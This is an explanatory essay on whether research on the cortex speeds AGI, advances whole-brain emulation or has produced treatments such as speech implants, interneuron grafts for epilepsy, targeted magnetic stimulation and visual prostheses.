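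A few findings about the cortex have helped with emulation, though. The clearest example concerns how to read a scan. In 2021 Simone Holler, Gregor Schuhknecht and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was nearly linear. A modeller can therefore use a synapse's size in a scan to estimate its strength, which a wiring map alone doesn't show. The researchers studied only one kind of connection, so others may need their own measurements.

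Brain emulation can also use the rule of Tsodyks and Markram, which comes from specific recordings in the cortex and which modellers build directly into their synapses. The like-to-like wiring rule is useful too. Billeh and colleagues used an earlier version of it to generate connections for their model of visual cortex. An AI engineer can let training find the connections, but someone emulating a brain without a complete map has to fill in the missing connections according to the wiring patterns of the real cortex.

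All this supports the sceptics' view that details of the cortex are more useful for emulation than for AGI. But these findings have improved only models of small patches, and nobody has built a working emulation of the cortex, so we don't know whether they are enough for one. The most valuable discovery now would probably be how the main types of cortical synapse change over hours and days in a living animal. Holler and colleagues' result lets an emulator estimate a synapse's strength when the animal died, but not how it would have changed the next day.

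## Would work on brain emulation lead to AGI first?

The sceptics treat AGI and brain emulation as separate beneficiaries of research on the cortex. Several people who have thought hard about emulation doubt that the two can stay separate. They argue:

1. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn which of its details matter.
2. They can learn this only by finding out what the details do, and in the process they will work out the brain's algorithms.
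3. Anyone who knows the algorithms can build brain-like AGI, which uses them without copying a particular brain.
4. That takes less work than finishing an emulation, so somebody will do it first.

If they are right, cortical findings would help to build AGI after all, by way of a project that was aiming at something else.

### From the 2008 roadmap to *Superintelligence*

Sandberg and Bostrom start from nearly the opposite view. They assume that details of the brain below a certain level don't matter, just as a computer emulator reproduces the bits and ignores the currents in the wires. If so, emulating a brain requires only a database of its parts at that level and the rules by which each part changes. For example, if the brain uses rhythmic activity to combine the features of an object into one idea, a correct copy of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for.

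But they also concede that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they need to know something about what the whole brain does in order to test the copy. The roadmap lists benefits to AI as a possible spin-off, for example if someone could simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently.

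At first, people who worried about AI mostly saw emulation as good news. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. One reason was that psychologists already know a lot about people and could help choose whom to emulate.

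A workshop after the 2011 summit came to a different conclusion. The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, according to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion that quotes the workshop's report. The main reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. The group had a strong motive to find an alternative to AI built from scratch, because it put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if such AI came first.

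One commenter there questioned the report's expectation that brain-like AI would come before emulation, arguing that simulated neurons will certainly come before emulated brains, but that turning neurons into an intelligent system might be as hard as turning transistors into one. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that engineers have a working example of how to arrange them, and that some parts of the brain are simpler than the whole. Results since then support the first commenter. The team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but this produced no useful AI because nobody knew how to connect them correctly.

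By 2014 Bostrom thought brain emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI modelled on the brain, before they could produce even a distorted copy of a human mind (*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, The Conversation). In his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI was fairly likely to come first even if emulation advanced quickly, because engineers could build AI from partial emulations.

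Leading AI researchers did not expect emulation to contribute much, and so far they have been right. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of respondents at AGI conferences included brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors did.

### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

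Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed case for the argument's second step. One of his posts discusses Randal Koene, the founder of the non-profit Carboncopies (MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). Koene very much wants emulation to succeed and expects that researchers will have to understand a good deal about the brain first.

Byrnes returned to the subject after the researcher known as davidad proposed a plan that, with unlimited funding, might produce human emulations before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that the plan appeals because people who work on AI safety could get more done if they ran faster as software. The next day, Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) compared two kinds of source code for an emulation. People who copied a brain without understanding it would write an enormous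 list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each, while people who understood it would write readable learning algorithms and take from a scan only the trained parameters, which hold one person's memories and habits.

Byrnes wishes the first kind of copy were possible, because a company could run it but could not easily modify it into something more powerful and less human. He gives eight reasons to think researchers can't build it, and two show the difficulty especially well.

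One example is the reflex that releases milk. When young animals suckle, the neurons in their mother's hypothalamus that make the hormone oxytocin all fire together every few minutes, and each pulse of hormone makes the milk flow. A programmer could reproduce just this behaviour with a line of code that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling, but Gareth Leng and other physiologists took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the neurons. No synapses or electrical junctions linked the cells, so the researchers had to find out what synchronised them, where the oxytocin around them came from, and what released it if spikes did not. In the model Leng's group published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other signalling chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

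These cells are unusually easy to study, and the physiologists knew exactly which behaviour they had to explain. Someone who emulates a circuit without knowing what it is supposed to do can't tell whether the model is right.

Byrnes's other example comes from the cortex. An animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food. According to Byrnes, it learns no aversion if the sickness follows within seconds or minutes, or only after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum described a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, an area involved in taste. After 15 to 30 minutes, a new taste sets off two chemical processes in the neurons there. One winds down after 3 hours and the other after 8, and nausea signals presumably interact with them while they are active.

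The usual timing rule for synapses applies to gaps of around 10 milliseconds, and eight hours is nearly three million times as long. A researcher who assumed that only the past few seconds affected these neurons would be unable to make sense of the data. An emulated person could live without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes affect ordinary thought. For instance, it seems easier to use an idea you had three hours ago than one you last thought about yesterday.

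These are good reasons to think that emulation needs far more than a wiring map and a standard model of the neuron, but they are weaker evidence that emulation researchers will discover how the brain's intelligence works. The physiologists learned how a mother releases milk, which doesn't help engineers build AGI. Emulation researchers might have to learn hundreds of facts like this before finding an algorithm that is useful outside biology.

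The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, gives the best reason to think that copying the brain could work. Evolution designed the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of the cell. The same isolation in ears and eyes has already let engineers build useful artificial versions. But Hanson says scientists might need up to a thousand years to understand brain cells well enough. His argument supports the possibility of emulation but doesn't show that it would come before brain-like AGI.

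Byrnes's case for the last step, that AGI would come first, is stronger. An AGI engineer who understands most of the brain's algorithms can fill the gaps with artificial parts that do the job in another way, but someone emulating a person can't, because the result would no longer be a copy of that person. They also have to transfer the person's memories, and some might be lost if the algorithms run best in a different form on chips. If emulations did come first, Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to follow within a couple of years.

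Companies would also have a financial reason to use the algorithms without emulating a whole brain. By djbinder's estimate, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

### Partial emulations

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and concludes that research aimed at emulating people does more harm than good. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very good for humanity, because it would be a general intelligence with human values. The harm would come from unfinished emulations, which could help engineers build superhuman AGI by other means, and the author thinks such AGI would most likely wipe humanity out.

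Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulation" for a model of one subsystem or a small volume of the brain. The Forum author uses the term more broadly, for anything that reproduces part of what makes human brains powerful, along with the tools and knowledge needed to make it. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, since a partial emulation need not speak, think or learn.

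An emulator has to reproduce many kinds of cells and processes, and some are much harder to study than others, so researchers will spend years able to reproduce only some of them. If these partial results are powerful, AI developers will use them, since they have more money and more practice at turning ideas into working systems. Otherwise, the researchers will still be a long way from an emulation. The author thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes progress will probably end up in that range. The author gives Flourish, a start-up looking for the brain's core algorithm, as an example of a company that would use the results.

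This overlooks partial emulations that are accurate but of little use to an engineer. A model of a patch of cortex could behave exactly like the original and still run far less efficiently than ordinary software, and someone would still have to extract the algorithm from it. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of a simple chip, but they didn't learn from it how the chip worked.

A working model would make that much easier, though, because researchers could experiment on it freely. Schons, who wants emulation to succeed, counts this as one of its main benefits. He describes emulations as a tool for studying the computational solutions found in nature "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

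### Ways around the problem

One proposal is to do all the research inside a single secret project and release nothing until the emulation works. The Forum author doubts that the project could stay secret for long enough, and its likely size supports that doubt. djbinder estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 people, including those who build the microscopes.

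Another approach is to copy the brain while avoiding any understanding of how it works. The author replies that such a project would fail, because researchers need small models to test their methods. Tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, so even a project that published no theory would give AI developers something to use.

Emulators could also copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slow chemical changes behind learning. This would keep developers from getting the brain's learning rules, but the copy couldn't learn and might be accurate for only about 30 seconds. The author thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

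In the LessWrong comments on Byrnes's examples, someone who worked on "lo-fi uploading" at an emulation workshop suggests skipping most of the neuroscience. He describes filling a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, then training a network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. The virtual mouse might be convincing, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The Forum author similarly worries that a human emulation with gaps filled by machine learning might act like a person for half a minute, then drift as learning methods that no human brain uses gradually changed it.

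The author makes an exception for wiring maps, which may be helpful on balance if the people who make them don't try to work out how the brain learns. An emulation project might also be worth trying if a company like Flourish had already found the dangerous algorithms, because the project could then do little further harm.

### How much would the money speed up AI?

djbinder thinks the effect on AI would be negligible. The 2026 memo estimates it by multiplying neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of relevant neuroscience that an extra $100 million would buy:

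3% × 7% = 0.21%

0.21% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 7% comes from comparing $100 million with annual spending of $1 billion to $2 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation. The memo gives the answer in days per year of the AI timeline, which is correct if someone spends $100 million every year. A single payment would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days in total, however far away AGI is. For example, if AGI is ten years away, neuroscience would bring it forward by 3% of ten years, or about 110 days. The $100 million would be 0.7% of ten years' spending, and 0.7% of 110 days is 0.8 days.

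The result depends on both inputs:

| Assumption | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Share of neuroscience bought | One payment of $100 million | $100 million a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's low case | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days | 2 days |
| Memo's central case | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days | 8 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs only $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2.2 days | 22 days |
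| 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| Memo's high case | 10% | 10% | 3.7 days | 37 days |

The $0.5 billion is a figure for basic neuroscience that the memo quotes elsewhere. The discovery is djbinder's own allowance for a sudden breakthrough. A 20% chance of saving five years averages out to one year saved per decade, or 10%, which djbinder considers generous.

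All these results are small, but they assume that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally likely to help AI. That seems doubtful for a project aimed at how the brain learns. djbinder says almost nobody is working on the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, so $100 million would buy much more than 7% of that research. Suppose it raised the chance of a discovery that saves five years by five percentage points. The expected saving would be 91 days, more than 100 times the memo's central estimate. The five points are illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for any particular figure, but the answer depends far more on this increase in probability than on total neuroscience spending.

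The argument from spending is the memo's weakest step. Companies and governments spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research, and $2 billion to $4 billion on the relevant neuroscience. djbinder reasons that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the money, the AI industry would be making an enormous mistake by not moving tens of billions into it. This suggests that neuroscience contributes about 2% or less.

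But a company that paid for a basic discovery about the brain would probably have to share the benefit with its competitors, so it could rationally spend too little on such research. Cheap research can also matter a lot. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats cost almost nothing compared with spending in the computer vision industry that later drew on them. And according to the memo, emulation research is too small a field to absorb a billion dollars quickly. If so, companies would have good reason not to spend tens of billions on it even if the first hundred million were very valuable. Current spending mostly shows what AI companies believe about neuroscience, and those beliefs could be wrong.

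djbinder and the Forum author are also asking about different things. djbinder estimates the average effect of a modest sum, which will probably achieve nothing for AI. The Forum author asks what would happen if a project came close to emulating a person, and isn't troubled by the past record, because neuroscience has so far had little worth taking. A project that came that close would also cost far more. With djbinder's central figures, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 77 days, and with the chance of a breakthrough, by more than eight months.

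### Is the missing ingredient in the brain?

Byrnes and djbinder disagree more about AI than about the brain. In the same LessWrong comments, Byrnes writes that he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI. If he is right, engineers still need another approach, and the brain is an obvious place to look for one. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, without help from emulation.

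If current methods are enough to build AGI, emulation will probably come later, with AGI's help. djbinder estimates that even with that help, it would take 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. AI developers would have no use for partial emulations by that time. The same is true if current methods lack something but engineers find it on their own first.

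The argument that emulation leads to AGI is strongest if the cortex has a way of learning that AI lacks. The hardest problem in brain emulation is working out how synapses change over hours and days, and engineers may need the same knowledge to build AI that keeps learning on the job. But the answer emulation researchers find could be a long list of chemical reactions for each type of synapse. Engineers would want to know what those reactions achieve, and finding out might take years of further work.

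Engineers have made a lot of progress without using the brain's learning rules, which favours djbinder's view. If they can also build AI that learns from experience for years without forgetting, and do so without those rules, most of the worry about partial emulations will disappear. If they get stuck on that problem, a laboratory trying to copy the cortex would be one of the likelier groups to solve it, and it would be hard to stop AI developers from using the solution.

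## What have findings about the cortex done for patients?

Doctors are already treating people with devices and cells that draw on research into the cortex, whereas an emulated human brain may be decades away. The sceptics' claim about medicine is therefore easier to check than their claim about emulation. A treatment supports their claim about medicine only if it depends on a particular finding about the cortex and works better than existing care.

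The kind of finding also matters. Some findings locate a function in the cortex, others identify a type of cell that fails in a disease, and others explain how a circuit computes. The dispute over AGI is mostly about the last kind.

### Speech from the motor cortex

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the neurons that control the muscles, and many people with it lose the ability to speak while their thinking stays clear. When they try to talk, their motor cortex still produces commands for the lips, tongue and jaw. A speech implant records those commands and turns them into words.

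Casey Harrell, an environmental advocate with ALS, has used one at home for about two years. Card, Stavisky and Brandman describe how surgeons placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in his left precentral gyrus, the strip of cortex that controls movement. The system then works like this:

1. Harrell tries to say a sentence, and the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons.
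2. About 12 times a second, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 speech sounds of English.
3. Language models combine these estimates with what they know about which words tend to follow one another, and choose a sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
4. The computer displays the sentence and speaks it in a copy of Harrell's own voice, made from old recordings.
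5. Harrell rates the sentence and can correct it with a cursor that he moves by brain activity or with his eyes.

In simplified form, the computer looks for the sentence with the highest score:

score = log P(speech sounds | brain activity) + λ × log P(sentence)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the recording, the second measures how plausible it is as English, and λ sets their relative weight. If "pat" and "bat" fit the recording equally well, the second term will still favour "the dog wants a pat".

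NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, an average of over five hours a day. He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences correct or mostly correct, and he was able to correct 13%. He has gone back to full-time work, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. The 99% in that title is presumably the share of individual words decoded correctly in tests. At that rate, about one in ten ten-word sentences would still contain a mistake, and conversation is harder to decode than test sentences.

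The implant passes the test for Harrell. He calls it more natural than any other technology he has tried, and the alternatives are slow or rely on movements that people with ALS eventually lose. But he is one patient, and nobody has compared the implant with other aids in a randomised trial. According to UC Davis Health (2026), the two obstacles that had kept such implants in the laboratory were achieving independent home use and long-term reliability. Harrell still needs a trained carer to connect the equipment, which takes about 20 minutes, and the researchers still update the software occasionally.

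Surgeons open the skull to place the implant, and a connector passes through the scalp. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed 14 people who had received implants in BrainGate, the long-running trial that Harrell later joined. Over about 12,000 days of use, they counted six serious events related to the device. None caused lasting disability or required removing an implant. The most common problem was irritated skin around the connector.

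This work relies mainly on findings about where functions are located in the cortex. In 1937 Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey published a map of the motor cortex, including the areas for the mouth and tongue, which they made by stimulating the brains of patients who were awake during surgery. But Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported in 2023 that electrode arrays in part of Broca's area, which doctors have associated with speech since the 1860s, picked up almost nothing useful from a woman with ALS. Arrays in the nearby premotor cortex let her communicate at 62 words a minute.

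The other decisive part was AI. The network learned the relation between brain activity and speech sounds from examples, so nobody had to explain how the cortex plans a sentence. Willett's group later released the woman's recordings and invited others to decode them. The best entry in 2024 used a language model to merge the outputs of several decoders, which cut the share of wrong words from about 10% to about 6%. All of that improvement came from software, since the brain data were the same.

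### Inhibitory cells for epilepsy

About a third of people with epilepsy don't get enough relief from drugs. In mesial temporal lobe epilepsy, seizures usually start in or around the hippocampus, and surgeons can remove the tissue. Samuel Wiebe and colleagues tested this surgery in a trial of 80 patients, published in 2001. After a year, 58% of those assigned to surgery were free of seizures that impair awareness, compared with 8% of those who stayed on drugs. But removing the tissue can damage memory, and some patients have seizures that start on both sides of the brain.

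Neurona Therapeutics, a company in San Francisco, adds cells instead. In the healthy brain, interneurons release a chemical called GABA that makes neighbouring neurons less likely to fire. *Effects of cell therapy on seizures in animal models of epilepsy* explains that patients with this epilepsy have lost many interneurons of certain types, which may leave too little inhibition to stop a seizure. Most of the lost cells came from the medial ganglionic eminence, an embryonic structure that supplies interneurons to both the neocortex and the hippocampus.

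The company grows cells of this kind from human stem cells and sorts them for purity. The patient starts taking drugs that suppress the immune system, since the cells come from a donor. A surgeon then uses brain images to guide a single dose into the hippocampus. *Clinical translation of pluripotent stem cell-based therapies* reports that in rodents, such cells form synapses with the host's neurons and release GABA when active. If all goes well, the patient stops taking the drugs after a year without losing the cells.

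Neurona Therapeutics' *Neurona Presents Updated Data from Ongoing Clinical Trials of Rezanecel (NRTX-1001)* (2026) covers 31 people who had received the treatment by March 2026. Results were available for 25 of them:

| Group | Patients | Months after surgery | Median fall in disabling seizures | Patients whose seizures at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose, one side, scarred hippocampus | 9 | 7–12 | 89% | 7 |
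| The same patients later | 9 | 13 onwards | 89% | 8 |
| High dose, one side, scarred hippocampus | 9 | 7–12 | 58% | 7 |
| Low dose, one side, no scarring | 3 | 4–6 | 100% | 2 |
| Low dose, both sides | 4 | 4–6 | 64% | 2 |

The 100% comes from a group of only three patients. Two had no disabling seizures, and the third improved by less than half or not at all. Oddly, the higher dose did worse, but groups of nine are too small for this to mean much.

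Everyone in these trials knew they were getting the cells, and people tend to join a trial when their seizures are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because in a trial of deep brain stimulation for epilepsy, published in 2010, patients whose implants were switched off had about 15% fewer seizures, far short of 89%. Neurona reports no serious harm from the cells or the surgery. Most side effects of the immune drugs were mild or moderate, and they cleared up in 14 of the 15 people who completed the course.

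A Phase 3 trial called EPIC will test the cells properly, against a sham operation. Patients keep a seizure diary for ten weeks, then two out of three receive the cells and the rest have the sham operation. The trial compares the two groups' seizures in months 4 to 6, after which the sham patients can have the cells too. *Phase 3 EPIC (EPIlepsy Cell Therapy) Clinical Trial Design* (Le, 2025) mentions immune drugs only for the treated patients, but *Phase 3 EPIC Trial to Evaluate NRTX-1001 Cell Therapy* (Meglio, 2026) describes a later version in which both groups take them. The later design is better, because patients could otherwise tell from the side effects which group they were in, and the drugs themselves might affect seizures.

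The trial's start date has slipped repeatedly. Le expected enrolment in the second half of 2025, Neurona Therapeutics (2025) then planned the first doses for early 2026, and by April 2026 the company was aiming for the second half of 2026. Without waiting for the result, UCB, a Belgian drug company, agreed to buy Neurona for $650 million, plus up to $500 million if the therapy meets later goals.

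This treatment is based on a finding about a type of cell, and only partly on research into the cortex, though some of the key early experiments were done there. *Cortical interneurons from human pluripotent stem cells*, a 2013 review, describes how grafted cells from this part of the embryo spread several millimetres through the cortex, while cells from neighbouring regions hardly moved. But patients receive the cells in the hippocampus, which is outside the neocortex. Neurona plans to move on later to epilepsy that starts in the neocortex. The treatment also doesn't require a full theory of seizures. As *Rewiring the seizing brain* acknowledges, the precise mechanisms of epilepsy are still unclear, and added inhibition could help even if lost interneurons were not the original cause.

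### Aiming magnets at depression

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces brief, strong magnetic pulses that make an electric current flow in the cortex underneath. For depression, clinicians usually aim at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the head that is often underactive in depressed people. The patient needs no surgery and comes in every weekday for about six weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the treatment in 2008. In a trial of 190 patients that Mark George and colleagues published in 2010, 14% of those treated recovered fully, compared with 5% of those who got a sham treatment.

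At first, clinicians found the target by locating the spot where stimulation made the thumb twitch and moving the coil about 5 centimetres forward. In 2012 Michael Fox and colleagues reported a possible reason why results varied so much. Stimulation seemed to work better at points whose activity tended to fall when activity rose in the subgenual cingulate, a region deep between the two hemispheres that is linked to sadness.

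Nolan Williams's group at Stanford used this to design a new treatment. Software first uses a scan of each patient's brain to look for the point in the left prefrontal cortex whose activity most consistently falls when activity in the subgenual cingulate rises. A camera system then helps keep the coil over that point during ten short sessions a day. After five days the patient has received 90,000 pulses, five times as many as in an ordinary six-week course of the same type. In the controlled trial, published in 2022, 11 of 14 treated patients met the standard for remission at some point in the next four weeks, compared with 2 of 15 who received a sham treatment.

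Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance, but the trial had only 29 patients and was too short to show how long the benefit lasts. It also can't show that the aiming helped, because the treated patients got a personal target, many more pulses and a compressed schedule, and any of these could have caused the benefit.

Richard Morriss and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the target alone in a British trial published in 2024. They assigned 255 people with treatment-resistant depression to standard stimulation at a point chosen from an ordinary brain scan or to a newer pulse pattern at a point chosen by connectivity. Both groups improved, and the researchers found no difference between them over 26 weeks. The trial doesn't rule out the Stanford method, because it used connections from a different region, the right anterior insula. But in 2023 Immanuel Elbau and colleagues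 checked the subgenual connection in about 300 patients from an earlier trial and found that it explained only around 3% of the variation in their outcomes.

Magnetic stimulation helps some patients, and the benefit depends on aiming at roughly the right place in the cortex. The evidence that mapping each patient's connections increases the benefit is much weaker. The main harms are headache and scalp pain, and fewer than one patient in a thousand has a seizure.

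### Artificial sight

People who lose their eyes or optic nerves usually still have a working visual cortex, so an implant can bypass the damage. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, a computer reduces it to a few outlines, and electrodes in or on the visual cortex deliver pulses of current. Each active electrode makes the person see a spot of light, called a phosphene.

To place the spots, engineers need to know how the visual field maps onto the cortex. Tatsuji Inouye worked out much of the map by 1909 from soldiers with bullet wounds to the back of the head. The centre of vision takes up far more cortex than the edges. In 1991 Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt estimated the relation as:

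M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75)

E is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and M is the number of millimetres of cortex per degree of the visual field. M is about 23 at the centre and 1.6 at 10 degrees. Electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart should therefore produce spots about 0.02 degrees apart at the centre and 0.25 degrees apart at 10 degrees.

That calculation treats spots as points, but in practice they are blobs that vary in size and often merge. In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported that a blind woman with 80 electrodes on her visual cortex saw spots, but she could not use them in daily life. More than fifty years later, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Over six months she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of objects. Six other people received Orion, an implant with 60 electrodes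 on the surface of the cortex. Some could locate a bright square or tell which way something moved, which is useful but much less than they would need to read a page or recognise a friend.

Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues found in 2020 that patients recognised letters much better when electrodes traced the shape in sequence, like a finger drawing on a palm, than when they all fired at once. This method relies on the cortex's map of the visual field and on the timing of stimulation. It doesn't solve the underlying problem that each electrode excites a mixture of neurons that normally respond to different edges. In a 2024 simulation by Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton, a film shown through 45,000 electrodes was badly blurred, although the same number of ordinary pixels gave a sharp picture.

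Of these four treatments, artificial sight would probably benefit most from a discovery about how the cortex computes. Machine learning helps less here than it does with speech. Engineers could train Harrell's decoder on sentences whose text they already knew, but a person who is blind can't supply recordings of how their cortex would respond to seeing a face. Engineers have to predict the right pattern of activity and then produce it with electrodes that each activate many cells.

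Strong stimulation of the cortex can cause seizures, and at least one Orion patient had one. Patients also depend on the company that makes their implant. Second Sight, which developed Orion, nearly went out of business in 2020 and left more than 350 people with an earlier retinal implant that it no longer supported.

### The competition from below the cortex

Deep brain stimulation, which usually targets areas below the cortex, has helped far more people than implants in the cortex have. A surgeon inserts a thin lead with several electrodes, and a battery under the skin of the chest sends steady pulses. More than 150,000 people have had the treatment, most of them for Parkinson's disease. The most common target in Parkinson's is the subthalamic nucleus, a structure about the size of a small bean. In 1990 Hagai Bergman, Thomas Wichmann and Mahlon DeLong showed that damaging it relieved the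 symptoms of monkeys with a form of the disease. Their finding shows that research on brain circuits can produce treatments, although the circuit they studied was not in the cortex.

Surgeons also use the method for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, with electrodes near the ventral striatum. Adjusting the device is difficult because symptoms change over weeks and the only measure is usually a questionnaire. Patel presents work by Nicole Provenza, Sameer Sheth and colleagues that may help. Their implants recorded the strength of a rhythm of about 9 cycles a second, and the researchers tried to predict each value from the ones before it. In the linear version:

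predicted xₜ = a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + … + aₙxₜ₋ₙ

The x's are successive measurements and the a's are weights fitted to the patient's data. A small gap between prediction and measurement means the activity is predictable. While patients were severely ill, the rhythm followed a regular daily cycle and was easy to predict. It stayed predictable in patients whom stimulation didn't help and became much less predictable in those who improved. A neural network in place of the linear formula also separated the two groups.

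The published version, from 2024, covers 12 patients. The researchers found the pattern in five of them and confirmed it in the other seven, a sensible check on a small sample. Surgeons can't yet use the signal to decide whom to operate on, because the difference appeared after treatment began, but doctors could use it to recognise that the current settings are not working. Again the finding concerns a structure below the cortex. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot in post-traumatic stress disorder, in which implants detected activity linked to fear in the amygdala, also below the cortex, and responded with stimulation.

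### From finding to patient

| Treatment | Laboratory or clinical finding | Early human test | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant in motor cortex | Monkeys learn to control the firing of a single neuron there, 1969 | First BrainGate patient moves a cursor, 2004 | 35 |
| Transplanted interneurons | Grafted cells spread through the adult brain of rodents, 1999 | First epilepsy patient, 2022 | 23 |
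| Magnetic stimulation aimed by connectivity | Link between target and subgenual cingulate, 2012 | First Stanford results, 2020 | 8 |
| Implant in visual cortex | Map of the visual field from war wounds, 1909 | Brindley and Lewin's patient, 1968 | 59 |
| Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's | Relief after damage to the subthalamic nucleus in monkeys, 1990 | First patients with electrodes there, 1993 | 3 |

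These figures depend on the starting date chosen. For the transplanted cells, the gap would shrink to 13 years if counted from 2009, when Scott Baraban and colleagues showed that grafts reduced seizures in mice. *Cell therapy for neurological disorders* (Righes Marafiga and Baraban, 2023) reviews the animal research that followed.

Findings reached patients sooner when doctors already had the equipment. Clinics had magnetic stimulation coils before anyone used brain connectivity to aim them, and surgeons were using deep electrodes for tremor by the late 1980s. When researchers had to invent a device or learn to grow cells, the process took decades. Speech implants needed better decoders as well as electrodes, and another 19 years passed between the first BrainGate patient and Harrell's operation in 2023. Speech implants, transplanted interneurons and implants in the visual cortex are all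 still experimental.

Some patients don't expect to live through such delays. *New Possibilities, New Responsibilities in Neuroscience* (Madanguit, 2026) quotes Walter Koroshetz, who directed the US government's main institute for neurological disease until 2026. He says people with ALS tell him that researchers plan for ten years while "I'm only going to live for three". He also calls some recent advances "almost miraculous". One of his examples is gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. The therapy replaces a faulty gene in neurons that run from the spinal cord to the muscles, so it owes little to research on the cortex.

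### When translation fails

One theme that Mineault (2026) draws from the past decade in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* is that "translational neuroscience continues to be hard." In August 2026, Patrick Mineault, who works on NeuroAI, revisited a 2014 book of essays, several by people who planned the large brain projects of the time. Some projects delivered what they had proposed. The Allen Institute published its atlases of cell types and connections, and researchers now have much better tools. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort that cost about a billion euros, did badly. It set out to simulate whole brains before anyone had measured many of the details a simulation would need, and its founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership in 2015.

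Better tools still have to lead to treatments, though. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Reflecting on a decade of BRAIN*, Koroshetz calls the US programme's first ten years a "tool-driven revolution", the physicist Freeman Dyson's term for a revolution that uncovers new things to be explained. John Ngai, the programme's director, wrote in 2025 that treatments for faulty circuits will depend on rich datasets like the map of mouse cortex. That hope is reasonable, but he named no treatment that had come from the map.

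Most detailed research on the cortex uses mice, and results in mice often fail in people. The best-known example is stroke, which often damages the cortex. In 2006 Victoria O'Collins and colleagues counted 1,026 experimental treatments for acute stroke. Doctors had tried 114 of them in patients, and almost the only clear successes were drugs that act on clots. None of the many compounds meant to protect neurons had become a standard treatment. Individual cells also differ between the species. In 2019 Rebecca Hodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute matched most cell types in human cortex to counterparts in mice, but the matching cells often used different genes. The genes for serotonin receptors, which many psychiatric drugs affect, were among those that differed most.

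Alzheimer's disease destroys large parts of the cortex, and knowledge of the cortex has so far done little to stop it. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues found that 99.6% of the drug candidates tested between 2002 and 2012 failed. More recent drugs slow the disease a little. In a trial of 1,795 people published in 2022, those who took lecanemab for 18 months declined 27% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. About one in eight of those on lecanemab had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. The drug removes clumps of a protein called amyloid, so it relies on the chemistry of the disease rather than an understanding of how the cortex works.

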